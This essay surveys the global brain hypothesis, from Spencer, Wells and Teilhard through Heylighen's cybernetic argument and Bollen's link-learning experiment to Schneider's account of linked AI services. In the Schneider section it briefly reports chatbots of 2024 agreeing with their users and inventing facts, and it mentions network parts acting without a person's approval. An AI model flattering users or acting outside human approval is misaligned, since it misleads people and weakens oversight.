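# The Global Brain Hypothesis

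## What the global brain hypothesis claims and where it came from

The global brain hypothesis holds that the world's people, software, machines and institutions are coming to act as one intelligent system, a "global brain" that senses, learns, decides and acts. Its parts are compared to nerve cells, which cannot individually understand a sentence but together form a brain that can. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011), the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen describes a network that solves problems and discovers new ideas without any person, organisation or machine controlling it. Some versions also include the living world. Many proponents also expect the whole network to give rise to superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field of thought.

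A simple example shows what "the network thinks" could mean. One sample question in Heylighen's review is "which birds cannot fly?", which engineers in the 2000s hoped the web would one day answer directly. Suppose someone now asks an AI model a harder question, such as which flightless birds are growing in number. The model queries a search engine, which ranks pages partly by the links that thousands of strangers have made to them. The pages rely on field biologists who counted birds on particular islands, conservation offices that paid for the counts, and volunteer encyclopedia editors who summarised them. The model compares the pages and writes a few paragraphs. The person who asked knows that one figure is out of date and corrects the encyclopedia article, so the next person to ask gets a better answer.

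Perhaps nobody in the chain knew the answer beforehand. One can describe the episode as a person using a tool, much as people use libraries, or as a group solving a problem that none of its members had solved. That group ability is called collective intelligence (some authors prefer "distributed intelligence"), and the group may consist of people, machines or both. Saying that the network itself thought is a much stronger claim, because it treats the nodes (every person, device or program that supplied information or computed something) as parts of a single thinker. Yet the question came from one person, and the biologists on the islands had purposes of their own. An AI agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and takes actions with tools, would complicate the case further. It might write to the conservation office and request a fresh count while the person slept, though a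 person would still have started the task.

### Four claims

Discussions of the global brain often run together four claims that need separate evidence:

1. Intelligence is rising in software, in institutions, in human minds and in the biosphere.
2. These four domains are becoming more interdependent: a change or failure in one alters more of how the others work.
3. The whole is, or will become, one intelligent system.
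4. Superintelligence will arrive by way of that system.

Each of these claims can be true without the next. Intelligence can rise in many places without connecting them, as when a chess program on an offline laptop improves with every version. Places can also depend on each other without forming a mind. When a large bank fails, for example, lenders on other continents may stop lending within days. A single worldwide system might also exist but not be very intelligent. Heylighen makes a similar point about Gaia, the Earth pictured as a self-regulating organism, which he considers primitive compared with a global brain. And superintelligence might come from one company's data centre while the rest of the network stayed much the same.

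The claims come apart in the other direction too. People and software could reach superintelligence together while species died out and institutions decayed.

Philosophically, the hypothesis rests mainly on the claim that the whole is one system. Proponents often describe the whole as a superorganism, an organism whose parts are themselves organisms. An ant colony is the usual example, and humanity would be another if the hypothesis is right. Proponents also appeal to emergence. In its weak form, emergence means that the behaviour of a whole follows from its parts but is unexpected given the rules the parts obey. For example, a traffic jam moves backwards along a motorway although every car in it is trying to go forwards. Weak emergence is common and doesn't require intelligence, so showing that the Internet does things its builders never expected would demonstrate emergence without establishing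 that the Internet is intelligent.

### What counts as intelligence

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across varied conditions. The definition has to be broad to fit all four domains. A program is more intelligent if it can complete more kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. A health ministry is more intelligent if it can contain an unfamiliar disease as well as a familiar one. For a person, the definition is close to ordinary usage.

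The biosphere is harder to classify as intelligent in this sense. A forest that grows back after a fire, a storm or felling reaches a similar state from different starting points. This alone doesn't show that it has a goal, because a marble also rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it is released. Before calling a forest or a planet intelligent, we would want to see it reach the same state by different means when the usual ones fail, and we would need a reason to call that state a goal.

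The definition doesn't require consciousness, so a system could meet it and feel nothing. It also doesn't specify whose goals the system pursues or whether they are good. This matters for institutions, since a ministry may serve its minister very capably but the public badly. The definition provides no common scale, so nobody can add a gain in software to a loss in the biosphere. It also excludes systems that only store information, such as an encyclopedia, because they pursue no goals. Heylighen judged in 2011 that Wikipedia was approaching a memory for the world but was still far from an active, autonomous global brain.

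### Society as an organism

Heylighen sorts the forerunners of the idea into three groups: writers who saw society as a living body, writers who wanted a universal store of knowledge, and writers who expected a higher consciousness to emerge. The groups disagree about which of the four claims matter.

The comparison of society with a body goes back at least to Aristotle. The British philosopher Herbert Spencer turned it into a systematic argument in *Principles of Sociology*, which began to appear in 1876. He argued that as societies and animals grow, their parts become different, take on separate functions, and come to depend on one another. Ironworkers must stop when miners stop supplying ore, just as the heart soon stops when the lungs do. Spencer recognized that citizens, unlike the cells of an animal, do not touch, but he replied that language does between people what nerve signals do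 between organs. He also sketched, without adopting it, a case for counting farm animals and crops as parts of the social organism because they shape how a society lives, an early hint of the version of the hypothesis that includes the living world.

Spencer, the founder of the modern version, held the interdependence claim in about as strong a form as anyone has and called society a living whole, but he did not attribute a single mind to it. In a higher animal, he argued, feeling is concentrated in the nervous system, and the rest of the body serves that system. In a society, every member can be happy or miserable, and there is "no social sensorium", or central seat of feeling. He concluded that society exists for the benefit of its members and has no welfare apart from theirs.

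Later sociologists mostly stopped comparing society to a body, partly for political reasons. Heylighen recalls the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, who calmed the rebellious plebeians by telling them that hands should not rise against the other organs, since the whole body would die. The comparison leaves little room for conflict between parts of society, and it tends to favor those already in power.

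### The universal encyclopedia

The novelist H. G. Wells thought people would have to build the world's brain. His *World Brain* (1938) collects lectures and essays, beginning with a talk at the Royal Institution in London in November 1936. He complained that the universities held the world's knowledge but had less influence on events than "an intractable newspaper proprietor". His remedy was a permanent world encyclopedia. Its editors would stay in constant touch with every university and research institute, receive, sort, summarise and compare what people knew, and send the results back out through schools, textbooks and the press. Microfilm would make the encyclopedia cheap to copy, so it could be kept in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa at once, and no single disaster could destroy it.

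Wells wrote of "a complete planetary memory for all mankind", but he also wanted the encyclopedia to have enough intellectual authority to direct collective life. He thought that shared knowledge would dissolve conflict between nations. In a 1937 lecture, also in the book, he warned against "an improvised knowledge dictatorship". He insisted that the encyclopedia stay open to correction and leave universities independent, but he did not otherwise say how an authority strong enough to steer the world would avoid becoming such a dictatorship. Heylighen objects that this strand trusts too much in planning. The world's knowledge changes constantly and depends on context, and no central office could keep it in one order that everybody accepted. The web grew without such an office, which supports his objection, but it has not brought the common understanding that Wells expected.

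### A higher consciousness

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, thought that evolution was producing the global mind. His January 1947 essay *The Formation of the Noosphere* describes a "noosphere", a layer of thinking substance that has spread over the Earth above the layer of living things. In his account of its anatomy, schools, libraries and traditions do the work of heredity by passing on what chromosomes could not carry. The world's machines form one connected mechanism, in which every new machine depends on the others. Radio, television and the first electronic computers link people into a "Brain of brains".

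He was more careful about this than his reputation suggests. He pointed out that people think and nerve cells do not, so any comparison between humanity and a brain has to allow for a large difference at every step. He conceded that no distinct centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared on Earth. He claimed only that minds in his own time were working together to reach results that no member could reach alone, citing the ideas of the atom and of evolution. Few people would dispute that claim, which describes collective intelligence. He predicted that the single centre would come later, and allowed that humanity might need several million years to get there. He based the prediction on a supposed law that consciousness increases with complexity, but in that argument he did not explain how a new centre would form out of people who already have centres of their own.

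Peter Russell, a British writer trained in physics, gave the idea its present name. His book was published in Britain in 1982 as *The Awakening Earth*, and an edition titled *The Global Brain* followed in 1983, though histories often date that title to 1982. The British edition includes a chapter on the emergence of a social superorganism. Russell compared the arrival of language among early humans with the joining of single cells into the first many-celled creatures. Much of the book concerns inner change, and according to Heylighen, Russell hoped that practices such as meditation might bring people worldwide into closer harmony.

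Russell and, later, the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress also argued that the world would soon have about ten billion people, roughly the number of neurons in a brain, and that a system of that size might pass a threshold and organise itself at a new level. Heylighen points out that the usual estimate for the brain is nearer a hundred billion neurons. Even if the numbers matched, that would not explain why people should organise themselves as neurons do.

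The fourth approach, Heylighen's own, tries to supply the missing explanation. Evolutionary cybernetics combines the theory of natural selection with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems. It owes most to the Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin, whose book *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) predicted that humans would merge into a larger being through direct links between their nervous systems. Heylighen asks how selfish individuals come to cooperate and what part the web plays in that process. He concluded from evolutionary biology that humanity was not yet a superorganism. CLEA, the Brussels research centre that houses his Global Brain Institute, states the hypothesis as a forecast that the Internet will increasingly serve as a distributed intelligence for humanity.

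In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) applies the forecast to superintelligence. He argues that an AI that only works on improving itself will meet diminishing returns, because reflection yields no new facts about the world. He thinks it more likely that people and AI will exchange data and suggestions across one network and make up for each other's limits. The premise is reasonable, but it doesn't show that new facts must come from such a network, since a single company's AI can run experiments too.

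### Vinge and the idea that everything happens at once

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, links between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he thought the Internet, as a joint tool of people and machines, might produce it first.

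In notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) kept AI, amplified human minds, and networks plus humanity from the earlier list, dropped biomedical improvement, and added "Digital Gaia". He used the term for sensors, processors and moving parts so small and numerous that they are in every object and communicate with one another. Despite its name, Digital Gaia has little to do with the biosphere. The two lists together give five routes, and Vinge stressed that they develop at the same time and affect one another. He asked what would happen if most or all of them succeeded.

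Vinge also counted the breadth of the list as one of the strongest arguments that superhuman intelligence would come. If each of the five routes had an independent one-in-five chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The chance that all five would succeed would be 0.2⁵, or about one in three thousand. Breadth is therefore a good reason to expect at least one success, but not to expect all five. If the routes help one another, as he believed, they are not independent. With the same odds for each route, all five are then more likely to succeed together, but the chance of at least one success falls because the routes also tend to fail together.

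Vinge's favourite precedent in 2010 was the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago. By that analogy, joint success would produce many kinds of mind in a short time rather than one. He left open whether the first to arrive would block the rest.

People now disagree mainly about where the decisive intelligence will be. Heylighen and the cyberneticists place it in the whole network of people and machines, which they expect to become steadily better organised. The philosopher Susan Schneider considers only AI services, which she argues may behave as a larger system once companies connect them. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) locates it in societies of people and AI agents, and emphasises the social institutions those societies will need. An older view, which Vinge traced to the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s, is that a single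 machine able to design better machines will far surpass everything else, including the network. Others doubt that there is a single system, and see many agents with different purposes using the same infrastructure.

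## The cybernetic case for a global brain

Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, tries to explain why a network of people and machines would acquire something like a nervous system that nobody set out to build. He argues that competition favors whoever does more with less, so transport and communication keep getting cheaper. An event in one place can then affect many others, which makes society less stable. This instability favors better ways of gathering information and acting on it, which eventually amount to a nervous system for society as a whole.

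### From cheaper messages to a nervous system

The American designer Buckminster Fuller used the word "ephemeralization" for the process of doing ever more with ever less. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen explains it by variation and selection. Companies, farms and churches try new methods. Other things being equal, the organization that achieves more for the same effort wins, whatever its goal, and its rivals copy it or disappear. Heylighen's examples include the speed of communication. A 10,000-byte letter that a courier carried for a month moved at about 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph carried about 3 bits per second, the first computer links of the 1960s carried 300, and by the time he wrote, fibre-optic cables carried billions.

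This step is largely sound, but competition reflects only the costs that competitors themselves pay, so a factory that saves money by polluting a river also looks efficient.

The next step in the argument concerns friction, by which Heylighen means anything that wastes effort or weakens a signal on its way. When a player hits the first in a row of billiard balls, it strikes the second, which strikes the third, until friction has used up the energy. On a smoother table the chain runs further. Heylighen gives no formula, but if each link passes on a fraction r of a disturbance, then rⁿ of it remains after n links. The disturbance falls below one per cent of its original size after seven links if each absorbs half, but only after 44 if each absorbs a tenth. Through such chains, a poor harvest can now affect factories in a second country, share prices in a third and jobs in a fourth.

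Long chains carry harm as well as goods. *Complexity and Information Overload in Society* (Heylighen, 2002) gives the example of a Belgian food scandal in which motor oil containing dioxin had probably got into vegetable oil that a recycler turned into animal feed. Chickens ate the feed, and people across the country bought the meat and eggs before anyone discovered the contamination. Some disturbances grow along the way, as when rising share prices attract buyers who push prices up further.

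Yet lower friction also speeds up corrections. If news of a shortage travels quickly, producers can respond before it gets worse. In 2002 Heylighen stressed the danger, arguing that rising efficiency reduces control, but in 2007 he stressed the remedy. He reconciles the two by saying that the stabilising effects will last, while the destabilising ones create pressure for new forms of regulation. He cites the evolution of the circulatory system as a precedent. It carried nutrients and hormones faster, but also microbes, and white blood cells evolved to keep up with them.

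On this account, society needs a control system that is better at noticing distant events, working out which ones matter and responding in time. Heylighen counts the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization as early parts of that system. He expects most of the rest to grow out of computer networks, with people as essential components.

### Society's organs and the market

To describe the system in more detail, Heylighen borrows a list of parts from the American systems theorist James Grier Miller, who held that everything from a cell to a society performs the same basic functions. Some of them deal with matter and energy. Mines and oil wells take in raw material as a mouth does, refineries digest it, roads and pipelines circulate it, warehouses store it as the body stores fat, and sewers and chimneys get rid of the waste. The others deal with information:

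| Function | In an animal | In a society |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | eyes, ears, skin | reporters, researchers, seismographs |
| Decoder | perception | experts, politicians, public opinion |
| Channel and net | nerves | telephone, post, mass media |
| Associator | learning at the synapses | scientific discovery, scholarship |
| Memory | memory in the neurons | libraries, schools, databases |
| Decider | higher brain functions | governments, markets, voters |
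| Effector | nerves that drive muscles | managers, engineers, drivers |

These functions need not match separate organs, since an institution can perform several of them or share one with other institutions. In 2007 Heylighen thought the Internet already served as society's channels and memory, and did a little of its sensing, decoding and acting. It had barely begun to associate and decide, the two functions people usually call intelligence.

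The decider is the hardest part of a society to find, because nobody decides for the whole. Heylighen's answer draws on William Powers, an American control theorist, who described behaviour as an organism's continuous attempt to bring what it perceives close to what it prefers. For example, a person whose body temperature falls below about 36.5°C shivers until it recovers. A good control loop also amplifies, so a small deviation sets off a large correction.

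Heylighen argues that a market is a control loop in Powers's sense. Demand sets the preferred state, the price reflects the gap between demand and supply, and production reduces the gap. Suppose a mine shuts, leaving buyers 100 tonnes of copper short, and each tonne still missing raises the price enough to draw 4 extra tonnes from other producers. The market settles with 20 tonnes missing, because the other producers supply 80. If each missing tonne drew 9 extra tonnes, only 10 would be missing. In general, the remaining shortage equals the original shortage divided by 1 plus the amplification, which is the number of extra tonnes drawn by each missing tonne.

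Nobody has to know the total shortage for this to work, so the market is a good example of control without a controller, though a limited one. Heylighen concedes that markets produce speculative bubbles and ignore pollution, and that a government has to correct both from outside. Strong amplification can also turn a shortage into a glut when supply responds slowly, for example if new mines take ten years to open. Market demand comes from people with money to spend, so it is at best a rough measure of what society wants.

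To have a brain, society would need more than a market. It would need what cyberneticists call a metasystem transition, in which several systems come under a new level of control, as when single cells became animals. Turchin, who introduced the concept, also found such transitions in the evolution of nervous systems. The simplest reflexes connect one sensor to one muscle, and more complex ones connect many pathways by a fixed program. Learning changes these connections, and thinking combines ideas that the animal has never encountered together. Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, argued that the web was about to start learning and then thinking.

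### A web that learns from its readers

In the mid-1990s, a web link stayed as its author had made it, no matter how many readers followed or ignored it. Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen worked on rules that would let readers change the links by browsing. Heylighen later described this as a form of stigmergy, which is coordination through traces that agents leave in a shared medium. Ants do this when they mark a path to food with scent. As more ants use the path successfully, the scent grows stronger and more ants follow it.

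*Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (Bollen and Heylighen, 1996) describes three rules for adjusting links between pages. When a reader goes from page A to page B, the link from A to B gains 1 point and the reverse link, from B to A, gains 0.3. If the reader continues to page C, a shortcut from A to C gains 0.5. The shortcuts and reverse links are guesses about what else might be useful, and readers test them by using them or not.

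For example, a small web might have four pages, about flightless birds, the kakapo (a flightless parrot), stoats (which hunt kakapo) and islands, with every link's strength starting at zero. Three readers go from Flightless birds to Kakapo and then to Stoats. A fourth goes from Flightless birds to Islands and stops.

| Link | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Flightless birds → Kakapo | 3 × 1 | 3.0 |
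| Kakapo → Stoats | 3 × 1 | 3.0 |
| Flightless birds → Stoats | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Flightless birds → Islands | 1 × 1 | 1.0 |
| Kakapo → Flightless birds | 3 × 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Stoats → Kakapo | 3 × 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Islands → Flightless birds | 1 × 0.3 | 0.3 |

The page on flightless birds now lists Stoats above Islands, although no reader has ever gone straight from that page to Stoats. If the next two readers follow the Stoats link and stop there, its strength will rise from 1.5 to 3.5 and it will pass Kakapo to reach the top of the list. If nobody follows it, its strength will stay at 1.5 while other links overtake it.

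For thinking, Heylighen and Bollen proposed "spreading activation", in which a program starts from the pages closest to a question and follows the strongest links outward. Suppose the Flightless birds page in the table starts with one unit of activation, and each page divides what it receives among its links in proportion to their strength. Kakapo receives 0.55 and Stoats 0.27. Kakapo then passes about three quarters of its share to Stoats, raising the Stoats total to 0.69, so the program would suggest the page on stoats to someone who had never typed the word. Their later prototype, given "building", "work" and "paper", produced "office".

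### What the experiment found

The first test used words instead of web pages. Bollen and Heylighen took the 150 most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts and connected them with links of small random strength. A visitor saw one word and a list of the ten words most strongly linked from it, chose the best association, and moved to that word, where the process repeated. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, the site that hosted the project, both runs of the experiment took place in 1995. The first run used only the direct and shortcut rules, and the second added reverse links. Bollen and Heylighen estimated that each run attracted about 600 people, who made around ten choices each.

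The lists improved quickly. At the start of the second run, the word "mind" led to "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After 600 choices across the whole network, the top four were "thought", "idea", "research" and "problem". After 4,200 they were "thought", "idea", "knowledge" and "view". Words also fell into sensible groups, including one with "age", "century", "evening" and "week". The guesses were of some use, since at least six of the 20 strongest links in the second run began as shortcuts or reverse links before visitors started choosing them directly.

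Visitors drifted towards a cluster of well-connected abstract nouns, so words outside it got too few visits to form good links. The reverse links in the second run reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. People also tend to pick from the top of a list, so a link can stay there just because it got there first. Still, the two runs produced fairly similar networks despite starting from different random link strengths. *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, a later paper by Bollen and Heylighen, reports a correlation of 0.58 between the final networks, where 1 would be a perfect match.

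They had not measured the visitors' own associations, so they could not say how closely the network matched them. They had a program, instead of people, browse 20 new networks using a fixed set of associations derived from the earlier results. The trained networks correlated with the program's associations at 0.82 on average, and with one another at 0.79. So the rules can recover a pattern of associations from a program that follows it consistently, but this does not show that they recovered the associations of the 1,200 human visitors.

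The network resembles a brain in how its links grow stronger. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between neurons strengthens when they are active within a short time of each other. Bollen and Heylighen applied the same rule to pages, strengthening the links between those that the same person reads in succession. In both cases, each change is local and the overall pattern forms without a supervisor.

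The differences matter more for the global brain hypothesis. An animal's brain learns partly from the results of its actions, and Bollen and Heylighen complained that the web had no such way to correct errors. Their own rules did not provide one either, because a link gained a point whether or not the next page was useful. They suggested that a real system should ignore links that readers quickly backed out of. Connections in a brain can also weaken, while links in the experiment only gained points and became weaker relative to others only when those gained faster. Since each new point counted for less as the totals grew, the network eventually almost stopped changing.

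Teilhard's caution that people, unlike nerve cells, think also applies here, since every visitor to the experiment knew that thoughts are related to minds. The network collected knowledge its users already had and arranged it so that others could find it. This is a useful kind of collective intelligence, but it is much more like a good index than a thinker.

### The 2007 predictions in 2026

Unlike most writers on the global brain, Heylighen set a time frame for his predictions. In March 2007, he expected most of them to come true within 10 to 20 years, a period that ends in early 2027. He added that one failed prediction would not be reason enough to abandon the model, but several would.

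His idea of a web that learns is his clearest success. Search engines and recommendation systems constantly adjust to what people click, watch and buy. He also imagined a software agent that would choose and order a product, which AI agents can now do. But the learning happens inside companies' own systems, using their own methods, and the paths readers take still don't change the links on the open web.

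He expected a computer immune system, modelled on the way white blood cells tell the body's own cells from intruders. This has largely come true as well. Many organisations run security software that learns what normal activity looks like and isolates any machine that departs from it. However, the software protects each customer separately, and it can harm the computers it is meant to protect. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

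Heylighen's prediction of an automated distribution network has not come true. He pictured tunnels under every street, in which conveyor belts would carry containers from robotic warehouses to people's basements and take their rubbish away. Engineers in the Netherlands were already testing prototypes. Warehouses now use many robots, and driverless vehicles and drones make some deliveries, but no city has built anything like the tunnels. He thought they would cost no more than roads, railways and sewers had, but the roads already exist, so a delivery company only has to pay for vans.

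His prediction of a global consensus on values is partly too vague to judge. If it means that nearly everyone condemns murder and theft and values health and friendship, it was already true when he made it. On the questions he called contested, the record is mixed or poor. Countries still disagree about the death penalty. He cited resistance to the euro as an example of the pressure against common rules. Eight more countries have since adopted the euro, but Britain has left the European Union. He thought the world was unlikely to divide into rival blocs, yet the United States and China now restrict each other's access to advanced technology.

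The predicted decline of hierarchies is even harder to judge. The argument was that capable units need less supervision, and that cheap communication lets organisations buy services they used to manage. A hospital, for example, can hire a cleaning company that also works for other hospitals, and tell it only which rooms to clean. Outsourcing has certainly spread. But a courier who works through a delivery app gets instructions from software that one company controls, and it is unclear whether this makes the hierarchy flatter or steeper. Heylighen also predicted mergers and global monopolies, so almost any change in the structure of business would fit his predictions. He was more definite in expecting governments, corporations and dictators to lose power over society, but so far that looks wrong. Indices of democracy have mostly fallen since the mid-2000s, and a handful of companies run the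 search engines, app stores and AI models that most people use.

He also expected better long-term control of the economy, and suggested that global communication might explain the low inflation and steady growth of the time. The financial crisis of 2008 followed within two years. It counts against his prediction but fits his earlier point about instability well, since losses on American mortgages brought down banks in Iceland.

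The successful predictions support the theory less than they appear to. Heylighen claimed that only a detailed comparison with an organism would yield such specific predictions, but by 1998 computer scientists had already proposed an immune system for computers, and search engines were ranking pages by their links. The prediction that relied most on the comparison with a body was the tunnels, which he called a real equivalent of the circulatory system, and it failed most clearly.

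### From needing coordination to getting it

The weakest step in the argument is from instability to better control, because a society may badly need coordination and never get it. White blood cells evolved because animals with better defences survived and left more offspring. Selection had many animals to act on, but there is only one global society, so no better-organised one will replace it if it fails to develop good controls.

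Heylighen relies instead on selection among the parts. Companies, agencies and professions adapt to their customers and suppliers, which makes the whole more efficient and coherent. Selection explains why a brake pad supplier makes the size that car makers want, but not why anyone would pay for something that benefits everybody a little, such as monitoring for new diseases. Heylighen and Bollen were more cautious in 1996. They thought a shared web might help people reconcile their goals, but saw "huge obstacles" and declined to predict whether a social organism would follow.

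Heylighen later answered that a shared medium can turn into a "mediator", which coordinates the agents who use it. An animal that pushes through tall grass flattens it for its own convenience. Others follow because the walking is easier, and flatten it further. Eventually the paths form a network, and it makes more sense to say that the paths direct the animals than the reverse. People turned such tracks into roads with lane markings and traffic lights. None of this requires altruism at the start, so he thinks it avoids the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by cheating, although both would do better if they both cooperated.

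Stigmergy can also produce new things. Wasps build nests this way, each adding cells according to what is already there. Heylighen's main example is Wikipedia, where one editor's change prompts another's and people who have mostly never met write good articles together.

This is the best part of the theory, and it shows that some coordination can arise without a plan. It works when a trace that helps the one who leaves it also helps whoever comes next. Many traces don't, such as the carbon dioxide that a coal power station leaves in the atmosphere, which is also a shared medium. The station's owner gets the benefit, while the harm falls mostly on others. Heylighen replies that unsustainable arrangements cannot last, and that changes in the agents, the medium or both will eventually end them. That is true, but the change that ends overfishing could be the collapse of the fishery rather than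 a treaty.

Heylighen's human examples also needed more than traces. Somebody had to design traffic lights and fine drivers who ignored them. Wikipedia has written policies, discussion pages and administrators who can block vandals. These are institutions, and the theory was supposed to explain where institutions come from. Heylighen acknowledged that the Internet had grown too fast to evolve good institutions, so it was efficient at moving information but much less efficient at organising people.

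He nevertheless expected the change to come soon, because people improve the medium and a better medium helps them to improve it further. To show how such a loop accelerates, Heylighen borrows a model of world population from the historian Andrey Korotayev and colleagues:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

Here N is the population, T is the level of technology, and a, b and c are constants. Population rises towards bT, the number of people that technology can support. Technology grows in proportion to its own level and to the number of people who might invent something. If population stays close to its limit, N is roughly bT and the second equation becomes dT/dt = bcT². Its solution is T = T₀/(1 − bcT₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(bcT₀).

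The model accounts for over 99 per cent of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962, but it no longer fit once birth rates fell. Heylighen suggests that the runaway growth has moved from the number of people to "human potential", meaning their health, education and wealth, though he admits that this is hard to measure. The forecasts he collected put the moment of infinite growth within a decade or two of 2040, but he did not want to rely on the date. One of them, a population extrapolation from 1960, gave 2026. The equations describe people and technology but contain no term for coordination, so even a perfect fit would not show that a mediator would emerge.

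### Last's three transitions

Cadell Last, a researcher at Heylighen's Global Brain Institute, looked for evidence in human history that coordination emerges. In *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* (2015), he identifies three times when separate human groups came under a new level of control. Each transition combined a new energy source with a new information medium, and a fourth may be starting.

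| Level of control | Energy | Medium | People in one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands and tribes | hunting | language | about 100 to 250 |
| Chiefdoms and kingdoms | farming | writing | from 1,000 to 100 million |
| Nation-states | fossil fuels | printing press | up to about 1.5 billion |
| Possible fourth level | solar and other renewables | the Internet | 8 to 12 billion |

The proposed mechanism is feedback between the two. Printing spread the technical knowledge people needed to exploit coal, and the wealth from coal let more people read. Each level also formed faster than the one before. The first took hundreds of thousands of years or more, the second took thousands, and the third took centuries. This gives Heylighen's theory a series of past cases it had lacked, in which better communication and larger-scale control went together.

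The pattern rests on only three cases, and they fit it less neatly than they appear to in the table. Last holds that the new medium has always come before the new energy source was secure. Farming began thousands of years before writing, so the claim depends on how late one dates a secure supply of food. The Inca, whom Last lists among the great agricultural empires, kept their records on knotted cords and had no writing in the usual sense. China had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but the industrial transition began in England. A new medium may help a larger system form, but it evidently doesn't guarantee one.

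Competition also drove the earlier transitions. Kingdoms absorbed tribes and nation-states absorbed kingdoms, often against their will, and each competed with rivals of its own kind. A worldwide system would have no rival of its own size, and Last doesn't say what would replace that competition, and leaves open what the new level of control would be. It might be a stronger United Nations, closer unions of states on the European model, a return to local government, or a new arrangement built on artificial and collective intelligence.

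## Schneider's argument from connected AI services

Susan Schneider, a philosopher of mind at Florida Atlantic University, thinks a global brain could form without a new level of government or any agreement on values. It could grow out of services that technology companies already run, as the companies use AI to join them together. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, sets this out as a formal argument, which she developed from lectures she gave in Lisbon. Schneider finished the text in January 2025, and the journal *Disputatio* put it online in January 2026, in an issue dated November 2024. The argument has four premises:

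1. AI keeps getting smarter until at least one system is "hyperintelligent", meaning either a savant or a superintelligence.
2. At least one such system is a global brain, a worldwide adaptive system that includes leading apps and search engines or cooperates with them.
3. People become two-way nodes in that system.
4. If the first three premises hold, those people become part of a global brain.

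She concludes that people who connect to such a system in this way become part of a global brain.

### Savants and linked services

Schneider uses "savant" to mean an AI that far outdoes people at some things and does badly at others. She contrasts it with "strict AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which would match a normal person across the full range of mental tasks. Schneider thinks AI could skip strict AGI, which is usually expected to come first and then improve itself into a superintelligence. A chatbot can write ten pages in seconds, and no engineer would slow it down just to match a human. If its weaknesses disappeared one by one, it could become superintelligent without ever having been humanlike.

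The chatbots of 2024 fitted her description. They could handle text, images and speech on almost any topic, but they invented facts, repeated biases in their training data and tended to agree with their users. The first premise was therefore true when she wrote it. It is also easy to satisfy because it requires only a savant, and in the paper she leaves open whether superintelligence will ever arrive. She went further in a 2025 interview with Eric Markowitz for the website Big Think, predicting that superintelligence would emerge from savants linking together. She gave little support for this beyond the point that models can influence and retrain one another.

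Schneider's main example of linked services is Alphabet, which owns Google. Suppose a woman books a flight from Lisbon. The airline's confirmation reaches her Gmail account, and the flight appears in her Google Calendar. On the day, Google Maps shows her when to leave and routes her around a traffic jam. Google detects the jam from the speed of phones in other cars, and it uses her phone's speed in the same way to help the drivers behind her.

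Schneider calls this "causal integration". Each service does its own job, but the services share databases and AI models and adjust to one another as data comes in. The company's goals guide them all. Integration also makes the services hard to leave, for instance when an office does all its editing in Google Docs. She exaggerates a little when she says Gmail makes it difficult to attach files from outside Google's cloud, since users can attach up to 25 megabytes of files from their own computers.

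Governments have similar reasons to integrate. A state that wants to watch its population or detect an epidemic early learns more from its cameras and sensors if one system combines their data. Joining many specialised services requires a general-purpose AI, so Schneider expects integration and intelligence to increase together.

### What she means by a global brain

Schneider offers a working definition. A global brain is a hyperintelligent artificial system that meets five conditions:

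1. It is a complex adaptive system, like an economy. Its parts learn from experience and organise themselves without complete central direction, and the whole can behave in unexpected ways.
2. It draws on a significant amount of Internet content.
3. It has many of the abilities of a human brain, such as attention, memory, prediction and face recognition.
4. It includes nodes, such as data centres, cameras and human users.
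5. Either it can set goals and pursue them by itself, or an organisation controls it.

The first condition involves weak emergence, the kind found in traffic jams. Schneider adds that parts lose options when they organise, just as a cell in an animal can do less than one living alone. She borrows the word "dissolvence" for this loss.

Schneider calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organisation controls it and "autonomous" if it acts on its own goals. One system could be both, for example if a company controlled most of it but some parts acted independently. They might defend a network against an attack without waiting for a person's approval. Acting independently doesn't require beliefs, desires or free will, so her standard for agency is lower than the ones philosophers usually apply to groups.

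Nodes also come in two kinds. A camera that films a beach sends information one way, which makes it a "u-node". The traveller with her phone is a "d-node", or dynamical node, because her speed changes Google's traffic estimate and the estimate changes her route. Brain implants would tighten this feedback loop, but Schneider thinks they may never spread beyond medicine, and her argument doesn't depend on them. She counts social media users as d-nodes already, because what they watch affects what the platform shows them next, which affects what they believe and watch.

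Heylighen described the older global brain as a single network that includes all its users and has nobody in control. Schneider's global brain can belong to one company, and several can exist at once. She doesn't claim that the whole Internet is one mind, or that a global brain would be conscious or self-aware. She takes a wait-and-see approach to AI consciousness in general.

She also calls the older view utopian, because its supporters did not anticipate misaligned AI, cyberattacks or social media bubbles. That is a little unfair to Heylighen, who wrote about information overload and long chains of failure in 2002. Schneider and Heylighen also disagree about how a global brain develops. Schneider says the process isn't Darwinian, because market forces, computing costs and regulation drive it. Heylighen treats competition between companies as a form of natural selection, so part of this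 disagreement is only about the word "Darwinian".

### Systems that nobody owns

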